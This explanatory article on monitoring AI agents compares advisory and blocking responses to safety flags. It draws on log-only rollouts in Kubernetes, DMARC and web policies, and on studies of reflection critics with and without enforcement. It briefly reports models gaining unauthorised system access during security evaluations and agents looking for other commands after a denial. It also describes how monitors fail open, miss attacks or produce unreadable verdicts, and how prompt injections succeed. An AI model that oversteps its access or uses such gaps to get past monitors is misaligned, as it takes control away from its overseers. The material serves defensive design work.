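# Advisory and blocking safety signals in AI monitoring: when a warning should become a denial

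## Possible responses to a flagged action, from a log entry to a denial

A monitor for an AI agent is a rule, a classifier or a second model that examines what the agent reads or does and flags what looks unsafe. Some flags are advisory, meaning the system logs them or shows them to someone while the action goes ahead. Others lead to a denial, which prevents the action from running. Whoever deploys an agent must choose one of these responses for every rule and can change it later. Changing a rule's response from advisory to denial is called promotion, and the reverse is called demotion.

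The agents discussed here are language models connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's booking database. They work in a loop until the task ends. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes a proposed action, such as a shell command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before its next step. A denial is possible because nothing changes in the outside world until the software runs the command.

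Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from an internal log. A user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

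### Where a monitor can look

A monitor placed before the action can check the delete command while the branches still exist, whereas one placed on the result checks the server's confirmation that they are gone. Anthropic lets users of Claude Code attach their own checks, called hooks, at either point. A hook that runs after the tool can still send the agent a warning but cannot undo what the tool did. Checking results makes more sense for what the agent reads, because instructions planted in a web page do no harm until the agent follows them, and a check on the fetched page still comes in time. Other designs allow checks at more points. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has eight, from the agent's startup to its shutdown.

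A monitor can also read the whole transcript after the session, when every action has already run. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes how AI companies do this with the agents their own staff use. Monitor models flag suspicious transcripts, then human reviewers judge them and decide what to do.

Seeing an action is different from being able to stop it, though the two are easily confused. Two papers build this distinction into their software. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) separates observation events, which only report activity, from decision events, which hold an operation back while monitors examine it. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) labels each recorded approval by whether anything could have paused the action before its side effects, so that later readers don't mistake evidence that arrived afterwards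 for a real gate.

Even a well-placed monitor blocks nothing when it crashes, unless someone has configured it to block on failure. On most events, a Claude Code hook that fails or times out lets the action through by default. So does a hook that exits with code 1, the conventional Unix signal for failure. To enforce a policy, a hook has to exit with code 2 or print an explicit denial. A setting reverses the default. The code-hosting company GitLab takes the opposite approach in *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature that gives an agent no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing.

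### The verdict and the response

The verdict is the monitor's judgement of an action, and the response is what the surrounding system does with that judgement. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts the two in separate pieces of software, which makes it easy to see how much the response matters.

POLAR assesses whether anyone could undo the action. For each tool, a human curator records what would reverse it: an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under some condition, a compensation that loses something (such as a cancellation fee), or nothing. The software then searches for a sequence of steps that would restore the earlier state. It scores each step between 0 and 1 and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step reduces the sequence's score to zero. Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service, not code, but the branch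 deletion would fit the scheme as an action that can be reversed only if somebody still has a copy of the work.

Three policies can act on that one verdict:

- The veto policy refuses the call if the search finds no complete way back, or if the score is below 0.80.
- The escalation policy looks through the user's recent messages for a word of consent when the search finds no way back. If there is none, it drops the call and asks for confirmation.
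- The advisory policy writes an entry in an audit log and never blocks.

Kang and colleagues withhold a comparison of the veto, escalation and advisory responses, which would have isolated the effect of the choice of response, because their records are incomplete. The archived averages for the escalation and advisory responses conflict with the table they had submitted, and the trial-level data and exact baseline are unavailable. The remaining results are for the veto, which raised the average task reward in eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, reward on airline tasks rose from 0.351 to 0.462. But in a separate test, a cruder variant that refused nearly every change gained about as much as the full system (0.087 against 0.080), so the airline gain may come more from refusing changes than from the quality of the verdict.

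In the retail tests, the veto mostly stopped returns, exchanges and cancellations, because these have effects outside the system that it cannot reverse. With gpt-oss-120B, reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Asking to return a parcel is an ordinary request, so denying it could be a mistake even if the verdict ("this cannot be undone") is correct. Kang and colleagues offer this only as a plausible explanation for the drop, since nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

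Most systems use a single word for both the verdict and the response, and the word doesn't reliably indicate whether the action will run. *AgentTrust* (2026) uses allow, warn, block and review, and formally defines "warn" as a verdict under which the action executes. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses pass, hold and block. "Hold" interrupts execution just as "block" does, although it sounds closer to "warn", and in the published algorithm either verdict ends the loop.

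DreamGuard uses a score for an action's immediate danger to decide whether to block it, and a combined score that also counts risk building up over earlier steps to decide whether to hold it. Risk builds up this way when, for example, an agent finds an internal file, copies it to a workspace and later creates a public link. To set the hold threshold, Lin and colleagues recorded the highest score in each of a set of runs known to be safe, then chose a threshold that only a certain share of those runs would exceed. They set the block threshold the same way, with a smaller share. The thresholds worked less well on another benchmark, AgentDojo, where DreamGuard interrupted 29.4% of safe runs, compared with 3.7% on the benchmark that supplied the runs for calibration.

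*RATION* (2026) uses "hold" in another sense. If a call breaks an explicit rule, the system blocks it and names the rule. If the call only exceeds a threshold for normal behaviour, the system holds it, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half to avoid interrupting again at the same level of activity. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for such systems, defines five decisions: allow the action, deny it, change its parameters, pause it for human approval, or suspend it when the context is too limited or contradictory to decide. The main question for any of these labels is whether the action runs.

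### Seven responses in order of force

| Response | Who receives it | Does the action run? | What a false flag costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Whoever reads the log later | Yes | Storage, and a little of the reader's time |
| Alert to staff | A security or safety team | Yes | An investigation, and some attention for the next alert |
| Warning in the agent's context | The agent | Yes, if the agent still goes ahead | A needless detour, if the agent takes the warning seriously |
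| Approval prompt | The user | Only if the user allows it | An interruption, and a run that stands idle until someone answers |
| Recoverable denial | The agent, with a reason | No | A retry or another route |
| Final denial | The agent, as a refusal or an error | No | That part of the task |
| Termination | The operator | No, and nothing after it runs either | The rest of the run |

The choice of response affects only the actions the monitor flags, so a harmful action that it misses does the same damage in every row.

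Suppose the rule catches the branch deletion. If the only response is a log entry, the branches are still deleted, but someone can use the entry to see what to restore if a colleague still has a copy. If the user wanted the branches deleted, the log entry does no harm. It also helps to show how often the rule would have been wrong, which is the purpose of log-only mode, where a rule records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. An alert changes only how soon a person finds out, which can determine whether a repair is still possible. GovAI recommends that companies publish the time between an attack and its detection.

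A warning in the agent's context has to reach the agent before it issues the command. For example, the monitor could attach a note to the list of remote branches that the request did not mention the server. After reading the note, the agent may delete only local branches, ask the user, or issue the same command anyway. Anthropic advises hook authors to write such notes as statements of fact, because text that looks like a system command can trigger Claude's defences against planted instructions. Claude then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as context.

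An approval prompt leaves the decision to the user. GitLab shows a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. A user who reads the card carefully will probably remember that they meant the local branches. If the user rejects the action, the agent receives a rejection signal and may try something else or stop.

In a recoverable denial, the software refuses the command and tells the agent why, in this case that the user never named the remote branches. The agent can delete the local ones and ask about the rest. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. If the user did want the remote branches deleted, the mistaken denial adds a step or two and perhaps a question. But an agent that knows which command failed may look for another that does the same thing.

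A final denial has no such workaround. GitLab's strictest setting hides a tool from the agent, and an agent whose plan depends on that tool gets an error citing governance policy. Under a rule like that, the agent could never delete a remote branch, even if the user explicitly asked, and the user would have to delete it by hand.

Termination ends the run, so the harmless local clean-up stops too. In OpenAI's software kit for building agents, a check on a tool call can end the run by throwing an error called a tripwire, or it can take the milder option of rejecting the call with a message. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it flags an attempt, it combines several responses by blocking the action, ending the task and alerting a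 human. Anthropic built it after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. A test run that ends by mistake can usually be restarted, so such a forceful response does less harm there than in the middle of a customer's work.

### Counting a monitor's errors

How strong the response to a flag should be depends on how often flags are correct. For example, a hypothetical monitor might check 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

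| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful actions that it flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Some sources instead give the false negative rate, the share of harmful actions that it misses, here 20%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 80 of 179, or about 45%.

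A monitor's precision depends on how common harm is. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, the same monitor flags 8 of those and about 100 harmless ones. Its precision drops to roughly 7%, meaning that more than nine in ten alerts are false, although the monitor itself is no worse.

The false positive rate also depends on whether it counts runs or actions. Lin and colleagues count runs, so a safe run is a false positive if any step in it triggers an interruption. A rate per action looks much smaller. If 1% of harmless actions are falsely flagged and errors are independent, a harmless run of 100 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Hardly anyone would notice if each flag only added a log entry, but if each flag terminated the run, most long runs would end before they finished their task.

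Evaluating a warning also requires its heed rate, the share of harmful actions that the warning alone prevents. At a heed rate of 100%, a denial would add no protection, and at 0%, a warning would be no more useful than a log entry.

### Four views on which response to use

One view is that a new rule should start in log-only mode and begin blocking once its record shows that it rarely flags harmless work. A second is that every safety flag should trigger a denial, because an agent can ignore a warning. A third is that the system should deny the action, give the reason and let the agent try another route, so that a mistake causes little disruption. A fourth is that the monitor should warn and leave the decision to the agent or the person, who may have information about the task that the monitor lacks.

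Much of this disagreement is about facts. If agents reliably change course when warned, there is less reason to deny their actions. The fourth view depends partly on agents heeding warnings and partly on users, because an approval prompt protects nobody if the user clicks "approve" without reading it. A wrong denial may force one retry or waste a night's work, and the size of that loss largely determines how reliable a flag must be before anyone uses it to block actions.

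## The case for logging first and blocking later

Security engineers who start a new rule in log-only mode do so for two reasons. They cannot write a good rule for behaviour they have not observed, and a rule that wrongly blocks live work does lasting damage, because the people it stopped will want the safeguard switched off.

Website security offers an example of the first problem. A content security policy is a header that a site sends with its pages to tell the browser which scripts may run, so that it can block scripts inserted by an attacker. Nearly every policy starts with a setting called unsafe-inline, which allows any script written directly into the page, including the attacker's. Report URI's *Ten Years of Web Security* explains that owners leave the setting there because removing it safely requires knowing every inline script on every page, and a wrong guess breaks the site. Report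 URI, which sells a service for collecting browser reports, recommends starting in report-only mode, in which the browser runs everything and reports what the policy would have blocked.

A company that first deploys a coding agent knows little about what the agent routinely does. Suppose it writes a rule against deleting branches on the shared server. After running the rule in log-only mode for two weeks, the company might find that the agent deletes a merged branch every night as part of the release routine. If the rule had blocked deletions from the first day, the company would have learned this from a failed release.

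The security company Wazuh makes a product called Lumen that inspects how staff and their agents use AI tools. Its documentation, *From monitor to enforce*, states that "blocking legitimate work is as costly as missing an attack." Wazuh gives no figures to support this, and it can't be true of every action. An agent can repeat a blocked web search in seconds, but a deleted database can't be recovered without a backup. The argument for logging first is strongest for rules that mostly catch harmless or reversible actions.

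### A safeguard without a log-only mode

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. It packages the programs into units called pods, and an admission controller checks each request to create a pod before the cluster accepts it. The check matters because a pod with the wrong settings can give whoever creates it full control of the machine that runs it.

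For years, Kubernetes' built-in check on pods was PodSecurityPolicy, which could reject a pod but could not just log that it would have done so. The project announced in 2021 that it would drop the feature, and removed it in version 1.25. Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation* (2021) lists the missing dry run and audit mode among the reasons. Without them, administrators could not safely add the policy to a cluster already in use, and the project could never turn it on by default. The design document for the replacement, Kubernetes' *KEP-2579* (2021), adds that the old feature rejected any pod that no policy covered. Administrators therefore had to write rules for everything before turning it on, and few people tested it. The old permission model also confused nearly everyone who tried to use it.

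### The steps from log entry to denial

The replacement has three modes. Audit mode writes each violation to a log, warn mode sends a message to whoever made the request, and enforce mode rejects the pod. Administrators set the modes separately for each namespace, a named division of the cluster that might belong to one team. They also choose among three standards. "Privileged" allows everything, "baseline" forbids the best-known dangerous settings, and "restricted" is stricter than baseline.

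Kubernetes' *Migrate from PodSecurityPolicy to the Built-In PodSecurity Admission Controller* describes how to get from no rule to a blocking one:

1. The administrator does a dry run, which compares the pods now running with the proposed standard, lists those that would fail and changes nothing.
2. The administrator turns on audit mode and leaves it on for a while, to catch programs that were not running during the dry run. Warn mode can run alongside it.
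3. For each unexpected violation, either the program's owner fixes the program or the administrator picks a looser standard.
4. The administrator switches that one namespace to enforce mode.
5. Once the existing namespaces are done, the administrator makes sure that new ones start with a suitable standard.

Administrators can use the log to learn what a denial would break, while a warning lets the person responsible for the program fix it before the denial arrives. In Kubernetes, people rarely create pods by hand. They submit a template, and software later creates the pods from it, so a warning issued only at pod creation would not reach the person who submitted the template. Kubernetes therefore applies audit and warn modes to templates as well as pods, although enforce mode applies only to pods.

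An administrator can also set a different standard for each mode. Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards with Namespace Labels* gives an example that blocks pods that fail the baseline standard and only warns about those that fail the restricted one. A company could likewise block a coding agent from deleting the main branch from the start, and log its deletions of other branches until the company knows which are routine.

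Log-only mode records only what happens while it is on. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a check of existing pods can miss scheduled jobs and services that have scaled down to nothing. Similarly, two weeks of an agent's logs could miss a task it performs at the end of each quarter. The logs also go out of date when the operator replaces the agent's underlying model, because the new model may use the same tools differently.

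### Two switches in Wazuh Lumen

Lumen covers several routes between a machine and an AI service, with components including a guard that runs as a Claude Code hook and a wrapper for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A new installation blocks nothing because the policy on every machine sets every rule to "log" and each machine starts in a mode called Monitoring. An administrator has to change both settings before Lumen acts on anything.

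Suppose the administrator wants to block prompt injection, which is instructions an attacker has planted in text the model will read. Nobody can edit the built-in policy, so the administrator copies it, changes the injection rule from "log" to "block" and assigns the copy to a machine. The machine is still in Monitoring, so it doesn't block anything yet, but the console now reports how many interactions the policy would have blocked in the last 24 hours. After reading that number, the administrator can press "Start enforcing" and confirm. A similar control puts the machine back in Monitoring.

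The 24-hour count is informative only after someone has promoted a rule in the policy. Under the original policy, no rule does more than create a log entry, so the count is always zero and isn't evidence of a clean record.

Two switches let a company decide what a rule should do and then try it on a few machines before the rest, but a rollout can stall at either switch. In version 2.10.0 and earlier, the Monitoring setting also did not apply to four of Lumen's components, including the Claude Code guard, so they kept blocking whatever a promoted policy was set to block. A team that relies on a log-only setting should check that it blocks nothing.

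Logging first also lets leaks through, as Wazuh acknowledges. In monitor mode, if an employee pastes a secret key into a prompt, the key reaches the AI provider as typed. Lumen logs the leak with the key masked, so the company can find it and replace the key, but it cannot retrieve the key from the provider. During the log-only period, the company accepts any harm the rule would have prevented.

### Log-only settings in AI guardrail products

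Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every tool call against the customer's policies. The policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Each policy is either active or in LOG_ONLY mode. In *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, AWS guarantees that a log-only policy changes neither the decision on a call nor the reply the agent sees.

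The gateway records whether the log-only policy matched the call and whether it would have changed the decision, a change AWS calls a decision flip. If an active policy already denies a call, a log-only policy that also forbids it counts as a match but not a flip. AWS calls flips the key signal for promotion, because a flip count that stays at zero means the policy would not block current traffic.

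A count of zero flips is weak evidence in a rule's favor, because a rule too narrow to catch anything also produces none. A high count is ambiguous too, because it doesn't separate attacks from ordinary work, so someone has to read the flagged calls. For policies that use a classifier's confidence score, AWS suggests starting with a threshold such as 0.7 and collecting scores over days or weeks of real traffic. The customer then judges samples from the high, middle and low ranges, picks a threshold and promotes the policy with one command, which can also demote it. AWS leaves the customer to decide how many errors to accept.

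AWS uses the name LOG_ONLY for a second switch, which applies to the whole policy engine. When it is on, the gateway enforces no policies, even active ones. An administrator who wants to test one new rule but sets the wrong switch therefore turns off enforcement for every rule. Both switches enforce by default, the opposite of Lumen's default, although AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises customers to test in log-only mode first to avoid unintended denials.

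Google's equivalent, Model Armor, screens requests to its Gemini models and the models' responses. According to more recent documentation, the screening also covers Google Cloud's MCP servers, through which agents call tools. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes two settings: "Inspect only" detects a request that breaks the rules but lets it through, while "Inspect and block violations" stops it. Logging is a separate option, so an administrator who chooses "Inspect only" without enabling Cloud Logging neither blocks the request nor records it in Cloud Logging. Blocking is the default for the templates that developers use to configure the filters.

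Microsoft's Foundry platform checks the user's input and the final output. A preview feature for agents also checks proposed tool calls and the tools' responses. The documented blocking action, "Annotate and block", shows a message in the test chat naming the risk and the checkpoint where it was detected. Microsoft warns that assigning a guardrail changes behaviour immediately, and advises trying it first on a model or agent that is not in production. Such a trial protects live work but covers only the requests that testers think of.

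Redpanda, a data-streaming company, has a guardrail action called "detect", which records a finding in the request's trace without blocking the request. According to Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* (2026), once a guardrail is switched from detecting to blocking, a person in a chat window receives the block message as if it were the model's reply. An agent usually receives an error with the code `guardrail_intervened`, and the software running the agent marks that turn as failed.

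A log-only record shows which calls a rule would have stopped, but not what the agent would have done after being blocked, how much work would have been lost, or how much harm the agent would have caused with a different command. To measure these, someone has to run the same tasks with enforcement on and off.

### Rules that never leave log-only mode

The main objection to logging first is that blocking may never follow. The largest body of evidence comes from email. The owner of a domain can publish a DMARC record to tell receiving mail servers how to handle messages that claim to come from the domain but fail authentication. The owner can request no action (the policy "none"), ask receivers to treat the messages as suspicious ("quarantine"), or ask them to refuse the messages ("reject"). Receivers can also send the owner reports on who is sending mail in the domain's name. The owner is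 supposed to start at "none", use the reports to find legitimate senders that would fail authentication, such as a newsletter service, and then move to "quarantine" or "reject".

Many domain owners who start with logging never go further. The share is smallest, at a little over a third, among the most popular domains (Chenard, *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, 2026). It is about half in two studies that used a list of the top million domains (Berezin, *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, 2026; Helme, *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, 2026). It is higher still in two larger samples, one of 5.5 million domains (DMARCguard, *State of Email Authentication 2026*, 2026) and one of 1.8 million studied by the company EasyDMARC (DMARC Report, 2026).

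| Survey | Date in 2026 | Domains with a DMARC record | Share not enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard | 14 August | about 57,700 | 36.0% |
| Berezin | 18 July | 458,467 | 53.1% |
| Helme | 13 June | 398,597 | 51.4% |
| DMARCguard | February | 1,670,975 | 57.9% |
| DMARC Report | Early in the year | 937,931 | 56.1% |

Berezin's figure includes domains that enforce on only part of their failing mail. Several of these surveys come from companies that sell help with DMARC, but the records are public and surveys of similar samples found similar results.

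A single snapshot can't show whether owners are stuck or have only just begun, but the EasyDMARC study allows a rough comparison over time. Eagle Country's *New Report DMARC Adoption Surges but Most Domains Still Don't Enforce Protection* (2026), a reprint of the company's press release, gives 523,921 valid records in 2023, of which 233,249 (44.5%) enforced. By early 2026, 411,935 of 937,931 (43.9%) enforced. The number of enforcing domains rose by 77%, so some owners did move from "none" to enforcement, unless the new domains enforced from the start. But the number of records at "none" grew about as fast, so the share that enforced barely changed.

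This is partly because many owners collect no evidence. Chenard found that 20.7% of domains with a record gave no address for the reports. The most common record in Berezin's data contains only the policy "none", with no address for reports. That exact text appears on 58,064 domains, and another 32,682 omit only the final semicolon. These owners are in log-only mode but receive no reports, so they won't learn anything more about their mail by waiting.

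In a comment under Berezin's article, a man who runs mail servers for his family gave his reasons for waiting. He said he already has trouble getting Google and Hotmail to accept his mail, and he fears that "quarantine" would make this worse. He also has no software to process the reports and no time to read them. Berezin suggested that he start by applying the policy to 25% of the failing mail.

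Email may overstate the risk that monitoring of AI agents will stay at logging and never move to blocking. If a domain owner enforces too early, the owner's own mail goes missing, while forged mail mostly harms other people. A company whose agent works on its own code bears the harm from both kinds of mistake, so it has more reason to move to blocking. A vendor whose agent runs on customers' machines is closer to the domain owner's situation, since customers complain to the vendor about wrong denials but bear much of the damage when the monitor fails to deny a harmful action.

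Few sites leave their content security policy in report-only mode. Helme's crawl of 819,002 sites on 13 June 2026 found 170,057 with an enforced policy and only 9,979 with a report-only one, and a site can have both. CentralCSP's *State of the Web 2026* (2026), published on 17 August, covers 521,442 domains, of which 114,974 have a policy. Of those, 90.8% only enforce their policy, 6.6% only report violations, and 2.6% do both.

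The content security policies that sites enforce are often weak. In Helme's data, 46.8% of policies still contain unsafe-inline, the setting that lets an attacker's script run. HTTP Archive's *Security* reports it on 92% of sites in its 2025 figures for script rules, though browsers ignore the setting when a policy also contains certain stronger ones. CentralCSP failed 91.0% of the policies it tested. Many owners use a policy only for a narrower job, such as preventing other sites from displaying their pages in a frame, so some of those failures are not stalled attempts at a stricter policy. Still, only 4.8% of the policies in Helme's crawl include an address for reports, so few of their owners are gathering the data they would need to tighten a policy.

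A team with a target for promoting its agent rules could loosen a rule until the log showed no unwanted blocks, then switch it to denial and count it as promoted. That rule would have a perfect record of zero flips in AWS's metrics.

### Deadlines, owners and new traffic

People usually reply that log-only mode should be temporary. EasyDMARC (2026) recommends treating the "none" policy as temporary. A company could give each of an agent's log-only rules an expiry date, name the person who has to decide about it, and start enforcing it on new traffic while old traffic is still under review. The evidence for each step is indirect because none of the surveys compares owners who took it with similar owners who did not.

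Deadlines do seem to make people act, but only as much as required. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require a DMARC record from bulk senders. Berezin attributes a clear increase in adoption to this requirement, but a record with its policy set to "none" was enough to comply, and a large share of domain owners left it at that setting. An agent rule should therefore have an expiry date by which someone must decide whether to promote it to blocking, rewrite it or delete it.

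Someone also has to choose what happens if the date passes without a decision. Automatic promotion to blocking would use the power of defaults, which Helme's crawl illustrates. Of the 289,021 sites that send a header asking browsers for error reports, about 97% direct the reports to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites and switches the header on by default. Unlike a reporting header, though, a denial that nobody has reviewed can stop people's work. Automatic deletion avoids that risk but loses the log.

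The case for named owners draws on Report URI's *10 Years of Web Security* (2026), which contrasts protections that improved by default with others that stalled "without active ownership". DMARC enforcement is among those that need someone to come back and finish the configuration. Larger organisations are more likely to employ such a person, and they enforce more often. In Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026), 83.4% of DMARC users among the thousand most popular domains enforce, against 57.4% among those ranked between 90,000 and 100,000. But popular domains are also more attractive to forge, so their owners may enforce because they have more to lose.

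Kubernetes is an example of enforcing a rule only on new traffic. It checks pods when they are created, so switching a namespace to enforce mode doesn't stop the pods already running there. This causes less disruption on the first day, but a program may be blocked unexpectedly months later, when its pod restarts. To reduce that risk, Kubernetes tests the existing pods when an administrator changes the setting and lists the ones that would fail. It also has a command that lists every namespace without an enforcement standard, which makes an unfinished roll-out easy to find.

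A company could block its coding agent from deleting remote branches in all new repositories and continue only to log deletions in old ones, where existing scripts may depend on them. This would not break anyone's established routine, but the old repositories, which probably hold the most valuable code, would stay unprotected until someone read their logs and started blocking deletions there too.

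## The case for binding every safety flag to a denial

A rule in log-only mode records harmful actions without stopping them. Supporters of binding denials therefore want every safety flag to block the action from the first day. Their argument is strongest when the harm can't be undone. If a monitor correctly flags a command that will delete a colleague's only copy of some work, but the command still runs, the colleague is no better off than without the monitor.

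A warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time, and people read more slowly than agents work. The agent itself may be a poor judge of the warning, because whatever led it to issue the flagged command, such as a misread request or an attacker's planted instruction, may also lead it to dismiss the warning.

### The cost of an ignored flag

Wang (2026) expresses this argument as a formula in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* and tests it on agents that review their own work. The model writes a plan, rereads it as a critic looking for anything dangerous, revises it, and repeats. Developers introduced this loop, called reflection, to improve results, not security. In the designs Wang examined, the software saves the criticism and carries on, even if the critic finds a danger.

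Wang separates two probabilities. The detection probability, p_d, is the chance that the critic flags a harmful step. The enforcement probability, p_e, is the chance that the software halts once the critic has raised a flag. An attack fails only if both happen, so

attack success ≥ 1 − p_d × p_e

If the critic catches 90% of attacks but the software never halts, the formula puts attack success at 100%, the same as with no critic. Raising p_d by one percentage point lowers the bound by only p_e percentage points, so when p_e is zero, a better monitor adds no security. Anyone who measures only how often attacks succeed can't tell a monitor that detects nothing from one whose flags the software ignores, and may spend money improving the wrong part.

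### The same critic with enforcement off and on

In each run, Wang planted a harmful step in the agent's plan, worded to look like part of the job, and put it back whenever the agent revised the plan. The tasks were ordinary, such as handling email, managing files and personal finance. The two conditions differed only in how the software handled the critic's flags. It logged them and continued when enforcement was off, but ended the whole run at any flag when enforcement was on, which is harsher than denying one step. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final plan achieved the attacker's goal, although both were also among the models tested.

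| Test | Attack success, enforcement off | Attack success, enforcement on |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, pooled set including open-weight models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| 50 tasks, five commercial models (range) | 26.4% to 58.0% | 0% to 2.0% |
| 200 tasks, the same five models | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo, three of those models | 56.2% | 15.4% |

The pooled set had about 200 runs in each condition, and the attacks that still succeeded there were against open-weight models. The 200-task test had 11,414 runs, but GPT-5.5 wrote most of its tasks as variations on the original 50. AgentDojo, a public benchmark built by other researchers, is a more independent check. Attack success on it fell to 2.5% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but only to 47.3% for Grok-4.

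Wang also ran each of the five commercial models on 50 harmless tasks with enforcement on. The software wrongly ended 4 of the 250 runs, or 1.6%. In all four, the plan contained cautious wording, such as a note to check the user's permission before going on, and the critic misclassified the precaution as a sign of danger.

Wang's conclusion that no deployed framework has a built-in way to halt on a safety flag is too broad. Wang bases it on five designs, including 2024 releases of the popular toolkits AutoGen and LangChain, which Wang inspected and then imitated in test code. Claude Code's hooks and OpenAI's agent kit can both stop an action, but a developer has to write the check and connect it, and many may not.

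### Where the formula and the measurements disagree

The experiment makes a better case for enforcement than the formula does. With p_e near zero, the formula predicts that almost every attack will succeed, but only 48.3% did. Wang attributes the gap to agents sometimes stopping on their own, so that p_e was small but not quite zero. A p_e that small can't explain the gap. Wang estimates p_d at 0.71, so for the formula to give 48.3%, the agents would have had to stop after about 73% of flags, in a condition where the software ignored all of them.

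With enforcement on, the formula gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.71, or 29%. The measured rate was 10.8%. A result that far below the bound contradicts it, although Wang counts the result as confirmation.

The mistake is in the proof, which assumes that any harmful step that gets past the software achieves the attacker's goal. Many do not. With enforcement off, one kind of attack succeeded in 72.4% of runs and another in only 4.2%. The formula therefore needs to start from s, the success rate without enforcement:

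attack success = s × (1 − p_d × p_e)

With s at 0.483, p_d at 0.71 and p_e at 1, the corrected formula gives 0.483 × 0.29 ≈ 14%. This is much closer to the measured 10.8% and within Wang's 95% confidence interval of 7% to 15%. The formula assumes that the critic is equally likely to catch attacks that would have worked and attacks that would have failed. If it caught 78% of those that would have worked, the result would match the measured rate almost exactly.

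Wang's proof also allows for several rounds of criticism, each with another chance to halt, but the final bound covers only one round. In practice the later rounds added little, probably because a critic that misses a step once tends to miss it again. For four kinds of attack on the commercial models, the planted step was still active in 6% to 10% of runs in the first round and in about 4% by the third.

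None of this changes Wang's main conclusion. When p_e is zero, attack success equals s however good the monitor is.

### A test in which warnings could not work

Under the formula, a flag can prevent harm only by causing a halt, but an agent that receives a warning might drop the dangerous step itself. With enforcement off in Wang's experiment, the agent still got the criticism and wrote a new plan, but the test then put the harmful step back, so the agent could not drop it for good. None of the 217 runs Wang followed over ten rounds settled on a clean plan, which is unsurprising when the attacker can always restore the step.

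If h is the heed rate, a warning alone reduces attack success to s × (1 − p_d × h). With a hypothetical heed rate of 80%, the 48.3% attack success rate in Wang's pooled set would fall to about 21%, compared with 14% if every flag caused a halt. Denial would still be safer, but the difference of about 7 percentage points is much smaller than the drop from 48.3% to 10.8%. Real agents' heed rates have to come from other experiments.

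Wang's attacker also has the unusual power to write directly into the agent's plan. A more familiar danger is an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page. When Wang planted instructions in the results of the agent's tools, attacks succeeded in two of 110 runs (1.8%) with enforcement off and one of 111 (0.9%) with it on. These counts are too small for a firm comparison. But if these rates held and half of all runs came under attack, enforcement would end more harmless runs than it saved from attack. It could still be worthwhile for a company that would lose far more from one successful attack than from several interrupted tasks.

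When the software ends a run, Wang counts the attack as failed, but the user's task is also lost, which the attack success rate doesn't reflect. Software that ended every run at the first step would score a perfect 0%. A fuller test would also report how many attacked tasks the agent finished safely, which would show whether removing only the harmful step would have been better than ending the run.

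### Missing and unreadable flags

Enforcement also depends on software that can read the monitor's verdict. Grok-4 did poorly on AgentDojo, and in the 200-task test, attacks on Grok-4.3 still succeeded 31.7% of the time with enforcement on. Wang attributes both results to hedged or oddly formatted criticism in which the software could find no verdict. In both cases, 87% of the enforced runs have no abort signal on record. But the signal would also be absent if the critic had found nothing wrong. Wang's main results do not include the text of the criticism, so the critic may have missed the attack in some of these runs.

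A system that turns every safety flag into a denial also needs a rule for when the software can't read a verdict. Wang's software continued the run, much as Claude Code lets an action through by default when a hook crashes. Stopping the run would block more attacks, but it would also end harmless runs whenever the criticism came back in an unexpected format.

Wang also trained a small language model to read the criticism and answer "halt" or "continue". The training penalised a missed halt more than three times as heavily as a needless one. On ambiguous criticism, a keyword list let 15.0% of attacks through, compared with 2.63% for the small model before training and 0.71% after it. But on one type of ambiguous criticism, the trained model stopped every harmless task, while the untrained model stopped none and let only 3% of attacks through. Wang used artificial criticism for these tests,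 so the exact figures may not carry over to real agents.

Some monitors miss so many attacks that enforcing their flags achieves little. Wang had ten open-weight models review plans containing disguised harmful steps. In the hardest condition, the best model let 16% of them through and the worst let through 99%. The worst was also the largest, so a company can't assume that a bigger model is a better monitor. Even with enforcement on, an attacker who could try eight versions of an attack got past the checks in 56% to 60% of cases.

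### Instructions to the agent and rules outside it

Where a company can state a rule exactly, it doesn't need to rely on a critic's opinion. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that treats the agent as untrusted and checks each action against written rules just before the action runs. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. FORGE can also translate instructions from ordinary language into Datalog.

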